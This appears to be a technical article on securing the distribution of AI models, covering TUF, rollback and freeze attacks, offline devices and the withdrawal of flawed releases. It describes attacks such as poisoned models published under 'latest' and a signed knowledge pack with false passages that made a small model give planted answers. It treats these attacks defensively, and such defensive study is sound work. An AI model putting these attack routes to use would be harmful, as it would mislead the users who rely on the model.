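Most of TUF would work for models unchanged, because it never looks inside the files it protects. The difficulties are that model hubs host so many repositories, many publishers sign nothing, and it is unclear what "latest" means for a model. A TUF client can reliably find a publisher's newest statement, but the publisher still has to decide which model that statement should recommend.

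### TUF, part by part

The signing thresholds, version numbers, expiry dates and order of checks carry over to model hubs unchanged. A 1.5-terabyte weight file needs the same kind of entry in the targets file as a small program, with a name, a length and a hash.

The entries need some adapting because a model consists of many files. In the earlier example the publisher packed each release into one archive, so a user who wants one part has to download everything. The publisher could instead list the manifest from its model signature. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing one root hash over the manifest so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single digest, and a targets file could do this. The client would check the manifest against the targets file, and then each model file against the manifest. The Coalition also suggests hashing very large files in portions, which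 could let a client detect a wrong file without first downloading a terabyte.

Large downloads also cause a problem for the timestamp, because a client checks every expiry date against the time the update began. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 763 billion parameters is about 1.5 TB, which takes about 34 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. The publisher could withdraw the model in that time. The client should therefore fetch the timestamp again just before it loads the model, which takes little time because the file is tiny.

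Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls frequently re-signed statements, or heartbeats, "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a narrow threat, but adds that they can be very important for some distribution systems. A hobbyist who tries out one model at home gains little from them, but the chatbot company gains more because its servers fetch the model again whenever it adds capacity.

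An attacker can still give a first-time client an old timestamp until that timestamp expires. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) addresses this problem for Linux packages by using the package list that most mirrors serve, which assumes that most mirrors are honest. TUF's timestamps carry signed version numbers, so a client could ask several mirrors and keep the valid timestamp with the highest number, and only one of those mirrors would need to be honest.

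Expiry dates work badly for abandoned models. Many people upload a model once and never come back. If their targets files had the usual one-year lifetime, clients would refuse models after a year even if nothing was wrong with them. Clients could instead warn the user that nobody maintains the model, while still requiring a fresh timestamp from the hub. This departs from TUF and weakens protection against stolen keys. If a thief steals the hub's online keys and uses them to keep clients on an old version, the expiry date on the publisher's file is what eventually stops the attack.

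The Update Framework (TUF) also doesn't cover systems assembled from several publishers' work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that developers often modify a model by adding parameters, called adapters, instead of changing its weights, and that some deployments combine several models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. TUF leaves the application to interpret combinations of files from separate repositories. The company that assembles the system could publish its own TUF metadata for the combination, but it would then have to monitor every publisher it depends on.

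### How large would the list be?

In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models*, the hub's public listing, counted 3,192,960 model repositories. Suppose that a snapshot of the whole hub needs 60 bytes for each, enough for a name of about 40 characters, a version number and punctuation. The list then takes up

3,192,960 × 60 = 191,577,600 bytes,

or about 192 MB. The table compares this with the weights of three models from the listing, at two bytes per parameter.

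| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | List as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 209 million | 0.4 GB | 46% |
| Spark-X2.6-4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 763 billion | 1.5 TB | 0.013% |

The smallest of these models would have about the same relative overhead as Python packages did with Mercury. For the other two, the list would add very little to the download. The hub has over 50 times as many repositories as PyPI had projects in 2014, but most language models are thousands of times larger than a typical package.

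Compression would shrink the hub's list to about 17 MB if it matched Mercury's rate of about 5.4 bytes per project, which I calculated from measurements by Kuppusamy and colleagues. Model names are longer than package names, though, and may compress less well. If the snapshot also included the hash of every targets file, the list would take up about 130 MB, or about 40 bytes per project, because hashes barely compress.

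The list would also change constantly. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), people created 1,145,805 model repositories on the hub in 2025, or one every 28 seconds on average. Their entries would add about 190 KB a day, not counting updates to existing models. A client that returns daily could download only the changes.

The hub would have to store about 600 GB of lists if it signed a new one for every new repository and kept each for a day so that slow clients could finish their updates. Signing every ten minutes would cut this to about 28 GB but would delay news of a release or withdrawal by up to ten minutes. Hugging Face also hosts a million datasets and 1.5 million applications, according to 凤凰网's news report on the company's autumn review, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Including those would increase the list's size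 from 192 MB to about 342 MB.

### Who would hold the keys?

The layout of the metadata also determines what an intruder can do. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attack in which an intruder steals a model registry's access credentials and publishes a poisoned model under the tag "latest". Systems that automatically pull the newest version then load the poisoned model when they restart. Such an intruder might also get the hub's online signing keys.

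Suppose first that the hub signs one snapshot for all its repositories. It holds the online snapshot and timestamp keys, while publishers with their own keys sign their own targets files. The intruder could then hide the May withdrawal from new clients for about ten months, as could the earlier thief who had the same two keys. Clients that downloaded the hub's list after the withdrawal are safe from this, even if they have never installed the model.

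Most publishers do not sign their models, so the hub would have to sign on their behalf. Python's plan for PyPI does this with online keys. TUF's specification forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install, since an intruder could use such a key to supply any model.

The hub also has to confirm which key belongs to which publisher. If it automates this, the intruder can replace a publisher's key with another. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* mentions an earlier design, Diplomat, that divides this authority between online and offline keys. A model hub could have its staff confirm established publishers with an offline key once a month and use the online key only for new publishers.

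A hub could instead divide the snapshot into parts, assigning each repository to a part by hashing its name. With 2,000 parts, each would list about 1,600 repositories in 96 KB, and a master list of the parts would take up 120 KB. A client that wanted one model would download 216 KB rather than 192 MB.

*Snapshot Merkle Trees* (Moore and Cappos, 2020), a draft addition to TUF, extends this idea with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one root hash is left. The hub would sign only the root. To check one entry, a client needs the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. Three million entries make 22 levels, so the proof is 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes.

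The saving weakens security, because each client sees only the entries it asks for. Suppose a company downloads the safety filter's entry in June and asks for the chat model for the first time in July. If it had downloaded the complete list in June, it would know that the chat model's targets file had reached version 3. Because it has only the filter's entry, an intruder with the hub's keys can give it version 2 without its noticing. To catch this, outside auditors would have to compare successive trees and raise an alarm if any version number fell.

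A third arrangement gives every publisher a separate TUF repository and uses the hub only as a mirror. Each publisher holds its own keys, including the online ones. An intruder at the hub can then hide the May withdrawal for only 19 hours, the same as an outside mirror could. The metadata for one publisher is only a few kilobytes, but every publisher needs a server that signs a timestamp each day, which is a heavy burden for a student who uploads one model.

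Clients also need a genuine root file for each publisher. If they get it from the hub on the first download, an intruder there can substitute a different one. If the hub runs the signing servers as a convenience, it holds the online keys again.

| Layout | Metadata for a new client | Holder of the online keys | What an intruder at the hub can do to a publisher with its own targets key |
|---|---|---|---|
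| One snapshot | 192 MB, perhaps 17 MB compressed | Hub | Hide a withdrawal from new clients for months |
| Divided snapshot | 216 KB, or under 1 KB with a Merkle tree | Hub | The same, and also deceive returning clients about models they have not looked up before |
| One repository per publisher | A few KB | Each publisher | Hide a withdrawal for at most a day; deceive clients that get their first root file from the hub |

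The layouts can be combined, so that large publishers with security staff run their own repositories and the hub covers everyone else with a divided snapshot. A proposed addition to The Update Framework would require several repositories to agree on a file before a client trusts it. A company could use this to require that both the hub and the publisher list a model, so an intruder would have to break into both.

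### Does a newer model replace an older one?

None of these layouts tells a client which model to run. For ordinary software, a client can usually refuse anything older than what it already has. The argument for doing the same with models runs as follows:

1. A publisher's models have a single order, so a client can tell which of any two is newer.
2. The newer model is at least as safe as the older one.
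3. Nobody who can get the newer model has a good reason to want the older one.
4. Therefore, a client that knows of a newer model should refuse the older one.

Models on a hub have no single order. Alibaba's Qwen team last updated two of its models on Hugging Face in August 2026, one with 28 billion parameters and, two weeks later, one with 180 billion. The larger model does not replace the smaller one, because it needs over six times as much memory. Hugging Face also lists a compressed copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and several altered copies labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning somebody has tried to remove the model's refusals. Different people publish these copies in separate repositories. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, and no single publisher could put them all in order.

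A publisher can handle its different model sizes and families by defining release lines. Its small chat model would be one line and its large chat model another, and a client would compare versions only within a line. People who make compressed or altered copies would need their own lines and would need to record which release they started from. Without that record, a user with a compressed copy of version 1.1 wouldn't learn that the original has a flaw.

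The newer model is not always safer either. Between March and June, version 1.0 of the example model was safer than anything newer. Newer releases may be safer on average, because publishers learn from their mistakes, but that doesn't help a user choose between two particular releases. It would be better to give each version a status, such as current, superseded or withdrawn, than to label one version "latest". In May the publisher could then mark 1.0 as current again.

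People also have good reasons to want old models. Researchers who repeat an experiment need the same weights, because a result from version 1.0 may not hold for 1.2. A company may find that a new release is worse in its customers' language or no longer produces the output format its software requires. A hub can serve these users by keeping superseded versions available to anyone who requests one by number or hash. The client must still prevent an attacker from substituting an old version that the user didn't request.

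Withdrawn versions are harder to handle because some people still need them, such as a laboratory studying the flaw in version 1.1. A client might offer a setting that permits withdrawn models, but an administrator in a hurry could switch it on and forget about it. Permitting only one exact hash would be safer.

The argument works much better for the publisher's statements than for its models. Statements have a single order, each new one fully replaces the last, and nobody needs an outdated statement to get an old model. A client should therefore refuse any statement older than the newest it has seen, then use the newest statement to choose a model that suits the user's needs. TUF clients already refuse older statements.

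### How a publisher can return to old weights

Suppose the publisher learns on 3 September that version 1.2 gives wrong medicine doses in Spanish and that version 1.0 does not. The publisher decides to move everyone back to 1.0.

1. At noon an employee signs targets file 5 with the offline key. The file lists version 1.0 under the same hash as in January and no longer lists 1.2.
2. The server signs snapshot 257 and timestamp 257.
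3. A company's client, which stored timestamp 256 and targets file 4 that morning, checks for updates. Since 257 is higher than 256 and 5 is higher than 4, it accepts the new files.
4. The client looks up version 1.0. If the company still has the January files on disk, the client hashes them, finds that they match and downloads nothing.

If an attacker had tried to push the same company back to version 1.0 in August, the weights and their January signature would have been just as genuine. But the attacker could not have signed a targets file numbered 5, so the company could have used the file's number to tell a legitimate return to version 1.0 from a rollback.

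The publisher also has to say which other files belong with the old weights. If it returned to the January weights but kept the June safety filter, users would get a combination that may be untested.

Some publishers might prefer to release the old weights again as version 1.3, so that simple clients treat the change as an upgrade. This works, but anyone who investigates a problem later will find the same weights under two version numbers, so the metadata should record that 1.3 has the same weights as 1.0.

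### When prompt updates spread a bad release

Freshness checks help users get new releases quickly, including flawed ones. A company that installed the flawed version 1.1 on its release day, 10 March, ran it for 63 days until its withdrawal on 12 May.

Waiting before installing a release helps only if somebody finds the fault in the meantime. A company that always waited two weeks would still have run version 1.1 for 49 days. If it did not return to 1.0 after the withdrawal, it would also have stayed on the flawed model for two weeks after the June repair because of the wait.

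Other faults show up much sooner. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that detects attacks on language models. The system's developers cite security vendors whose updates flagged harmless activity and broke customers' systems. They therefore release each new version of their detection models alongside the old one, so customers can move over gradually and easily go back.

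A publisher could mark urgent repairs in its signed metadata, so that clients wait two weeks for ordinary releases and install urgent ones at once. A thief with the targets key could mark a malicious release as urgent, so the publisher should require at least two signatures on that metadata.

### A sketch for the example model

TUF's entries can hold extra information, so the publisher could use them to record each model's release line and status. A simpler design is to put this information in a separate file, the release list, and make that file another TUF target. Any existing TUF client could then download and verify it. The table shows what the list might contain in July, with invented and shortened digests.

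| | Release 1.0 | Release 1.1 | Release 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Small chat model | Small chat model | Small chat model |
| Status | Superseded | Withdrawn | Current |
| Urgent | No | No | Yes |
| Weights | 41c7… | 8d02… | e95a… |
| Tokenizer | 7b19… | 7b19… | 30fe… |
| Prompt template | c6a4… | c6a4… | 5d81… |
| Safety filter | 12ee… | 94b3… | f07d… |

The targets file would have entries for the release list, the safety filter, and the manifests of versions 1.0 and 1.2, but not for version 1.1, so even a client that ignored the status column could not get 1.1 through TUF. The release list would keep the hashes of 1.1 so that users could recognise copies they already have.

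A client would first update its TUF metadata and read the release list. It would choose a release from the user's line, download the manifest and the files, and check each file against its digest. It would fetch the timestamp again before loading the model.

Each column describes a set of files that the publisher tested together, which rules out the mix-and-match attack with the March filter. But if the filter's team fixes a fault in August, users do not get the fix until somebody signs a new release list that names the new filter. The publisher could instead write "June filter or any later one", but some users would then run combinations that it had not tested.

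The template's digest can also be checked while the model is running. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a filter that hashes the template in use, compares it with a trusted reference, and falls back to a neutral default if the two differ. If the reference came from the March manifest, the filter would accept the March template forever, but with a reference from the current release list it would reject that template in July.

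### A pointer in a transparency log

The publisher could also announce its latest release in a transparency log. In June it would sign a pointer, a short statement that 1.2 is the current release of the small chat model, and add it to the log. In July a client would search the log for the newest pointer.

An ordinary log's proof does not rule out later entries, so the client would have to read the whole log. A better structure has one slot for each release line, and a proof for the slot shows its current contents. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a related system called Chainiac. Developers sign each release and send it to independent servers, or witnesses, which check it and sign it together. The witnesses also sign a Merkle tree of the most recent versions.

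An attacker could still replay last month's tree with all its signatures. The client therefore needs a date on the tree and a limit on its age, just as it needs an expiry date on TUF's timestamp. Somebody must still sign regularly, even with a log.

The log adds protection against a dishonest hub. An intruder with the hub's online keys could sign a false snapshot for one victim and show everyone else the normal one. TUF gives the victim no way to compare the two. If clients accepted only logged snapshots, the intruder would have to put the false one in the log, where the publisher could see it, or persuade enough witnesses to sign two conflicting logs.

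Timestamped metadata and the log work well together. If the hub logged the hash of its snapshot every ten minutes, it would add 144 entries a day, and publishers could check that each snapshot lists the right version number for their files. Renewing a pointer every day for each of the hub's 3.19 million repositories would add about 37 entries a second.

### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have published a working TUF system for a model hub. The nearest proposal, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), would record an AI package's path when one registry copies it from another. The publisher signs the package, the registry adds its own signature, and the record lists which registry has authority over which names. Because TUF assumes a single trusted repository, the paper suggests using it for updates inside each registry and the new record for the path between registries. If a company's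 internal mirror held version 1.1, the record could show where the files came from, but TUF would have to show that they were out of date.

Work on signing models mostly addresses other questions. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and prove facts about their training data. Their proposal could still make TUF easier to adopt. A proposed addition to TUF would let developers sign metadata with Sigstore identities, so a publisher that already signs its models with Sigstore would not need to manage a separate targets key.

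## How can a device without a network refuse an old model?

TUF limits how long an attacker can hide a withdrawal by making each timestamp expire soon after it is issued. This works only if the client knows the date and can fetch new timestamps often, and many devices that could run a small model cannot do both. A phone's owner can change its date. A car's computers often have no reliable clock. Some factories keep their equipment on isolated networks, and staff carry updates in by hand.

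Suppose engineers on a ship use the publisher's small chat model to look up repair procedures on a computer with no internet connection. An agent in port supplies updates on a USB stick. The engineers installed version 1.0 in February. If the agent copies a release on Monday and the ship loads it on Thursday, a 24-hour timestamp has expired and the computer rejects a legitimate update. If the publisher makes timestamps last 60 days to suit ships, the one it signed on the morning of 12 May stays valid until 11 July. An attacker who swaps the stick on 10 July can then install version 1.1, which the publisher withdrew 59 days earlier.

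A wrong clock makes this worse. If the ship's computer resets its clock to 1 January after a power cut, it will then accept any timestamp the publisher has signed since that date.

### Sequence numbers

A device can refuse an old model without a clock or a network by checking a sequence number that may only rise. *RFC 9124*, by Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, describes what a signed manifest for device firmware should contain. It is an informational document, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet. It requires every manifest to carry a sequence number and a device to reject any manifest whose number is lower than one it already holds.

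The publisher of the example model could number its manifests like this:

| Manifest | Date | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | Version 1.0 |
| 2 | March | Version 1.1 |
| 3 | May | Version 1.0 again, after the withdrawal of 1.1 |
| 4 | June | Version 1.2 |

A ship that loaded manifest 3 in May will refuse manifest 2 in July. The ship in the example still has manifest 1, so it will accept manifest 2 and install the withdrawn model. Moran and colleagues describe this as a separate threat, in which a device that has been offline for a long time accepts firmware that is newer than its own but older than the latest, because it cannot know about later releases. The device can use the sequence number to reject older releases, but not to detect that somebody is withholding newer ones.

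The publisher may use the date and time of signing as the sequence number, so several offices can issue manifests without agreeing on a shared count. Devices must still treat the value only as a number.

For the long-offline device, RFC 9124 relies on an optional expiry date. A device with a secure clock must reject an expired manifest. A device without one can display the date and ask the user to confirm, since people usually know what day it is. If the March manifest gave an expiry date of 10 June, the ship's engineers would see in July that it had expired. Asking the user helps against a stranger who tampers with the stick, but not against a user who wants the old version. For that case, RFC 9124 suggests online confirmation, for example from a trusted timestamp server.

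The document also advises that the last firmware a company issues for a device should carry no expiry date, because otherwise the device would eventually reject the only firmware it can get. Abandoned models would need the same exception. If a publisher later repairs a "final" release, however, an attacker can replay the unrepaired version to offline devices for as long as those devices exist.

*CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into a file format, which was still a draft in June 2026. The device checks the sequence number before it carries out any instruction in the manifest. If it holds several valid manifests, it must choose the latest. If the latest one fails, the device may fall back to the one before, depending on the application's policy. This fallback is sensible for a device that would otherwise be unusable, but an attacker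 who can make the new release fail could use it to bring back the old one.

### Where the device keeps the number

RFC 9124 leaves physical access to the device out of scope. Someone who can reach the ship's computer could copy its disk in February and restore the copy in July, which would return the stored sequence number to 1.

A hardware monotonic counter prevents rollback because its value can only increase. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in cloud computing, compares several kinds. Some Intel processors have offered counters to programs running in SGX, a protected area of the processor, but these were too slow and too restricted to be practical. Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many computers, also have counters, but they are slow and wear out fairly quickly. eMMC flash storage, from version 4.4 of the standard onward, has a small replay-protected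 area with a counter that is faster and lasts longer.

Slow counters matter less for models than for the databases and cloud services that most of this research is about. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports that raising an SGX counter on Windows took 60 milliseconds on average. With that delay simulated, a storage service that raised the counter for every operation completed about 12 operations a second. For a device that raises its counter once per model release, a few times a year, the delay would be negligible and the chip would not wear out.

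*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a system that links stored data to a hardware counter. PALÆMON keeps a version number *v* in an encrypted database and compares it with the counter *c* at start-up. If *v* ≠ *c*, the program exits. Otherwise it raises *c* by one before accepting any request, so *v* stays behind *c* while the program runs, and the two must match again before it can restart. If an attacker restores an old database, *v* is lower than *c* and the program does not start.

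A ship's computer could compare the sequence number of its installed manifest with a counter in the same way. It should load and test the new model before raising the counter, because afterwards it cannot return to the old manifest, even if the new model is broken. The counter cannot protect the device from a model that was replaced or recalled in an update it has not received.

### A trained model in trusted hardware

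Rollback can also threaten a model after training, when the attacker owns the server that stores it. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) trains sets of decision trees, not language models, on sensitive records such as health data. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter.

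The training adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether it used a particular person's record. Each run uses part of a fixed privacy budget. Between runs, the trusted environment encrypts the model and the remaining budget and saves them to the server's disk. The server's owner cannot read this file, but could return a copy saved before the budget was used. The owner could then repeat the same computation many times with fresh noise and average the noise away.

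To prevent this, the system keeps a short value, the freshness tag, both in the saved file and in a protected store such as a TPM. After run *k* with input data *x*, the tag is

*t*ₖ = H(*t*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ),

where H is a hash function and the first tag is zero. Each tag therefore depends on every input so far. A training run goes as follows:

1. The trusted environment opens the saved file and compares its tag with the one in the protected store. If they differ, it does not start a new run.
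2. It computes the next tag from the new data and writes it to the protected store.
3. It trains the model and deducts the cost from the privacy budget.
4. It saves the model, the remaining budget and the new tag to disk.

If the computer crashes during step 3, the store holds the new tag and the disk holds the old one. With a plain counter, the system could detect this mismatch but could not tell whether a crash or an attack caused it. Here the environment requests the last input again, recomputes the tag, and continues only if the result matches the tag in the store. It reuses the same random values, so the owner learns nothing from the repeat.

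The main change from an earlier system, ElephantDP, is the order of steps 2 and 3. ElephantDP updated the protected store after the computation, so the owner could stop it before it saved anything and rerun it as often as desired, learning a little each time from how long the computation took.

Kirschte and colleagues designed this to protect privacy and do not discuss how publishers distribute models. The same check could stop an administrator from restoring version 1.1 of the chat model from a backup after the company had moved to 1.2. The company would not learn from the check that version 1.2 exists.

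### Trusted time in cars

A device that is occasionally online can get the time from a server it trusts. *Uptane*, by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, adapted TUF to cars in 2016. A car contains many small computers, each controlling something like the engine or the door locks. One of them, the primary, downloads updates and passes them to the others.

The researchers first worked out what would happen if a carmaker used TUF unchanged. An attacker on the network could carry out a freeze attack without stealing any key, because the car's computers had no reliable clocks and might not notice that the metadata had expired. Their solution is a time server, which the car should contact about once between ignition cycles:

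1. Each computer picks a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and sends it to the primary.
2. The primary forwards the nonces to the time server.
3. The server signs each nonce together with the current time.
4. The primary checks the signatures and passes the answers on.
5. When a computer next starts, it verifies the server's signature, updates its time and picks a new nonce.

The attacker cannot reuse yesterday's answer, because it contains yesterday's nonce. Kuppusamy and colleagues conclude that, with the time server, an attacker can freeze the primary only with stolen keys for the timestamp role, the snapshot role, and the director role, which Uptane adds to choose the software for each car. Even with those keys, the freeze ends when the first of the remaining signed files expires.

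The analysis does not cover theft of the time server's key, which would let a thief sign old dates and make expired metadata acceptable again. An attacker who blocks the time server also leaves a car at its last known time, when the old metadata may still be valid. A car therefore needs a limit on how long it will go without an answer from the server. Because it has no clock, it could count ignition cycles instead.

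A new computer has no last known time. Uptane's *best practices* say a computer must receive a fairly recent time as soon as somebody powers it on or resets it to factory settings. They also recommend installing a current set of metadata at the factory.

Uptane gives the carmaker a second way to notice a problem. Each computer signs a report of what it has installed, and the primary sends the reports to the director. If the reports differ from the last update, the carmaker can investigate. If each report includes the computer's latest known time, the carmaker can also tell whether someone keeps resending an old one.

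The ship could also use trusted time, but less precisely. A signed time on a USB stick proves only that the current date is no earlier than the one signed. If the computer keeps the latest signed time it has seen and rejects earlier ones, old sticks cannot turn its clock back. An attacker can still stop the clock from advancing by withholding newer times.

### A signed answer to a random challenge

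Uptane uses a nonce to prove that a statement about the time is recent. A publisher could use the same exchange for a statement about the model itself. Before installing a model, the device would send the publisher's server a nonce and the digest of the model's manifest. If the manifest is still current, the server would sign the nonce and digest together. The device would install the model only if the signature verified.

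In July the server would refuse to sign for version 1.1, and no old answer would match the new nonce. With a 128-bit nonce, an attacker who had recorded a million earlier answers would have a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10³² of having one that matched. The device does not need a clock or a record of earlier versions, so the method also protects a first installation. But it needs a good source of random numbers, because a device that produces the same nonce after every restart will accept a recorded answer.

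The ship could do this by hand. The computer would display the nonce, an officer would send it to the publisher from another machine, and the answer would come back on a USB stick. If the answer took three days to arrive, the publisher could have withdrawn the model in the meantime, and the engineers would not learn of that or any later withdrawal unless they repeated the exchange.

The drawback is that nobody can install a model without the publisher's cooperation. If the server breaks down, the ship cannot reinstall even a current version after a disk failure, and if the publisher goes out of business, no device can install the model again. The signing key also has to stay online, where a thief could use it to approve old releases.

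| Method | Release older than the installed one | Withdrawn release newer than the installed one | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number in ordinary storage | Refused, unless the attacker restores old storage | Accepted | Nothing outside the device |
| Sequence number backed by a hardware counter | Refused | Accepted | A protected counter |
| Expiry date with trusted time | Refused once expired | Refused once expired | A recent signed time and regular re-signing |
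| Signed challenge | Refused | Refused | An answer from the publisher for each installation |

### The Raspberry Pi experiment

Very little research tests these checks on a device that runs a language model. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, preprint, October 2026) tests them on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. Both authors work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this field. They disclose this, say they used no company software, and have released their code and data.

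The updates in the experiment contained documents, not model weights. The system looked up relevant passages in a local collection and gave them to the model along with the user's question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This method can give an offline assistant new information without new weights, but it cannot repair a fault in the weights, such as the one in version 1.1 of the example model.

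Each update, or knowledge pack, held text passages and a search index, with a signed manifest of their hashes. The main pack contained 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The Raspberry Pi took 28.8 minutes to convert them into the numerical form the index requires, but only about 4.4 milliseconds to verify the finished pack. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to build packs elsewhere and for devices only to verify them.

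For the update tests, the manifest also included a pack identifier, a sequence number, an expiry time, the model that produced the index, and the name of the signing key. The device stored the sequence number of its installed pack and two of the publisher's keys, one current and one revoked. The tests compared a simple check with a layered one. The simple check accepted a signature from any key on the device and compared the file hashes. The layered check also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry time that had not passed, a compatible index, and a signature from the named key, which could not be revoked.

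They tried eleven packs: one genuine update, nine attacks and one pack with false content.

| Pack | Simple check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current pack issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Index built for a different model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with the revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
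| Signed with the revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Correctly signed pack with false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

The simple check accepted six of the nine attacks and the layered check accepted none. For the genuine pack, the median time was 4.53 milliseconds with the simple check and 4.55 with the layered one. The additional checks add almost no time because they only compare a few short values.

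The layered check got its perfect score only after a correction. The first version tried the signature against every key on the device, then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest. A thief with the revoked key could sign a pack and name the current key in its manifest. The revoked key verified the signature, the current key passed the revocation test, and the device accepted the pack. An internal review found the mistake. The check was changed to use only the named key, and all the tests were rerun with this attack added. The same people wrote the checks and the attacks, so the result shows only that the corrected program handles the cases they thought of. The mistake is easy to repeat in a model verifier that keeps old keys to check old signatures.

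The pack with false passages was new, unexpired and signed with the right key, so no freshness check could have caught it. It targeted 30 questions that a three-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. Afterwards the model answered none correctly, gave the planted answer to 14 and declined to answer 15.

The layered check also depends on several assumptions that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list but did not test:

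- An attacker cannot reset the stored sequence number. If the device keeps it on a removable memory card, restoring an old copy of the card defeats the check, and a hardware counter would be needed.
- The device authenticates changes to its list of keys. Otherwise an attacker could add a key or undo a revocation.
- The device keeps a separate sequence number for each pack identifier, so that an update to one collection doesn't block an update to another.
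- The files that the device loads are the same ones it checked, with no chance to swap them in between.
- A crash during installation cannot leave the new pack in place with the old sequence number, or the reverse.

Expiry relied on the device's own clock, with no trusted source of time. The signing key was generated on the Raspberry Pi for convenience, whereas a real publisher would keep it elsewhere. The tests cut off the network in software and did not cover attacks through USB sticks or by insiders, which are the likelier threats to a ship or factory with no connection.

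The checks would work just as well for weights, since they compare only the manifest's fields and the files' hashes. A seven-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per weight takes up at least 3.5 GB. At the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, hashing it would take about 11 seconds, over 2,000 times as long as a pack, and a Raspberry Pi may be slower. Any signature check already requires this hashing, so checking a sequence number and an expiry date as well would add only a tiny fraction of a second.

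## How can a publisher withdraw a release it has already signed?

The checks described so far compare a release with a more recent statement from its publisher. When the example publisher withdraws version 1.1 on 12 May, no repaired version exists yet, so the statement has to be about the flawed release itself. It also has to reach people who already have the files.

### Why revoking the key does not help

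Signing systems let a publisher cancel trust by revoking its key, but this is the wrong way to withdraw a single flawed release. Revoking the key would also cancel trust in version 1.0, which users should go back to in May, and a publisher that signs through Sigstore has no long-lived key to revoke.

A January 2026 discussion on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, helps show what revocation is for. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Gutmann (2026) argued that designers should start from the threats rather than a particular technology. He named two threats, a thief who signs malware with a stolen key and an attacker who supplies an old signed program with a known flaw. He left the answers blank, and Bachmeyer (2026) filled them in.

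When a key is stolen, Bachmeyer's revocation notice gives the time of the last signature known to predate the theft. An independent timestamp service has recorded when each signature existed. Signatures from before the theft remain valid, though the tool should warn the user that the key was later compromised. Later signatures are invalid, and the publisher must re-sign any genuine releases from that period with a new key.

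Suppose a thief steals the publisher's long-lived key on 20 May and signs a malicious "version 1.3" in late June. The publisher finds out in July and revokes the key as of 20 May.

| Release | Signed | Result of the check after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January | Valid, with a warning about the key |
| 1.1, flawed | 10 March | Valid, with a warning about the key |
| 1.2, repaired | June | Invalid until the publisher signs it again |
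| "1.3", malicious | Late June | Invalid |

This revocation deals with the theft, but it leaves the withdrawn version valid and invalidates the fix. The publisher could backdate the revocation to 9 March so that clients reject 1.1, but it would then have to re-sign everything else it had signed since that day. It would also be announcing a false date for the theft, which might lead companies to search their systems for malware that never existed.

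The method also needs a trustworthy date on every signature. A bare-key signature from the model-signing library has no date, so a client could not tell whether it was made before or after the theft. Sigstore can mark its own compromised keys with the time of the compromise, so older signatures still verify. But if a thief takes over a publisher's account, Sigstore leaves revocation to the identity provider.

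To deal with the old signed program, Bachmeyer says packaging tools must warn users before they install an older version over a newer one. This relies on a version number inside the signed data, which a model signature may not include. The warning would also not help in May, when the flawed version is the newest.

### Five ways to withdraw one release

The publisher needs a method that affects version 1.1 and nothing else. The table compares five.

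| Method | Who learns of it | Effect on a pinned or cached copy | What an attacker who blocks messages can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files from the hub | Anyone whose download fails | New downloads fail; cached copies keep working | The deletion, by supplying the files from a mirror |
| Remove the release from signed TUF metadata | Clients that update their metadata | New downloads through TUF fail; cached copies keep working unless the program checks them again | The removal, until the old timestamp expires |
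| Mark the release as yanked, retracted or deprecated | People choosing a version, and some who pinned one | Usually none beyond a warning | The mark |
| Publish a security advisory | People who read advisories or use a scanner | None until somebody acts | Little, if the user has other sources of news |
| Sign a status statement | Clients that look for one | A client can refuse both | The statement, unless the client requires a recent one |

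### Deleting the files

Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* explains that owners can delete their repositories. Uploading version 1.2 does not remove 1.1, and anyone with the commit hash can still fetch the old files until the publisher deletes them.

Experience has led package repositories to restrict deletion. In 2016 a developer in a dispute over a package name deleted all his packages from npm, the main repository for JavaScript software. One of them, left-pad, had about a dozen lines of code and over 15 million downloads. Projects large and small stopped building, and npm republished the package, according to *Package Deletion Policies* (Denbraver, 2025), a guide for people who run repositories.

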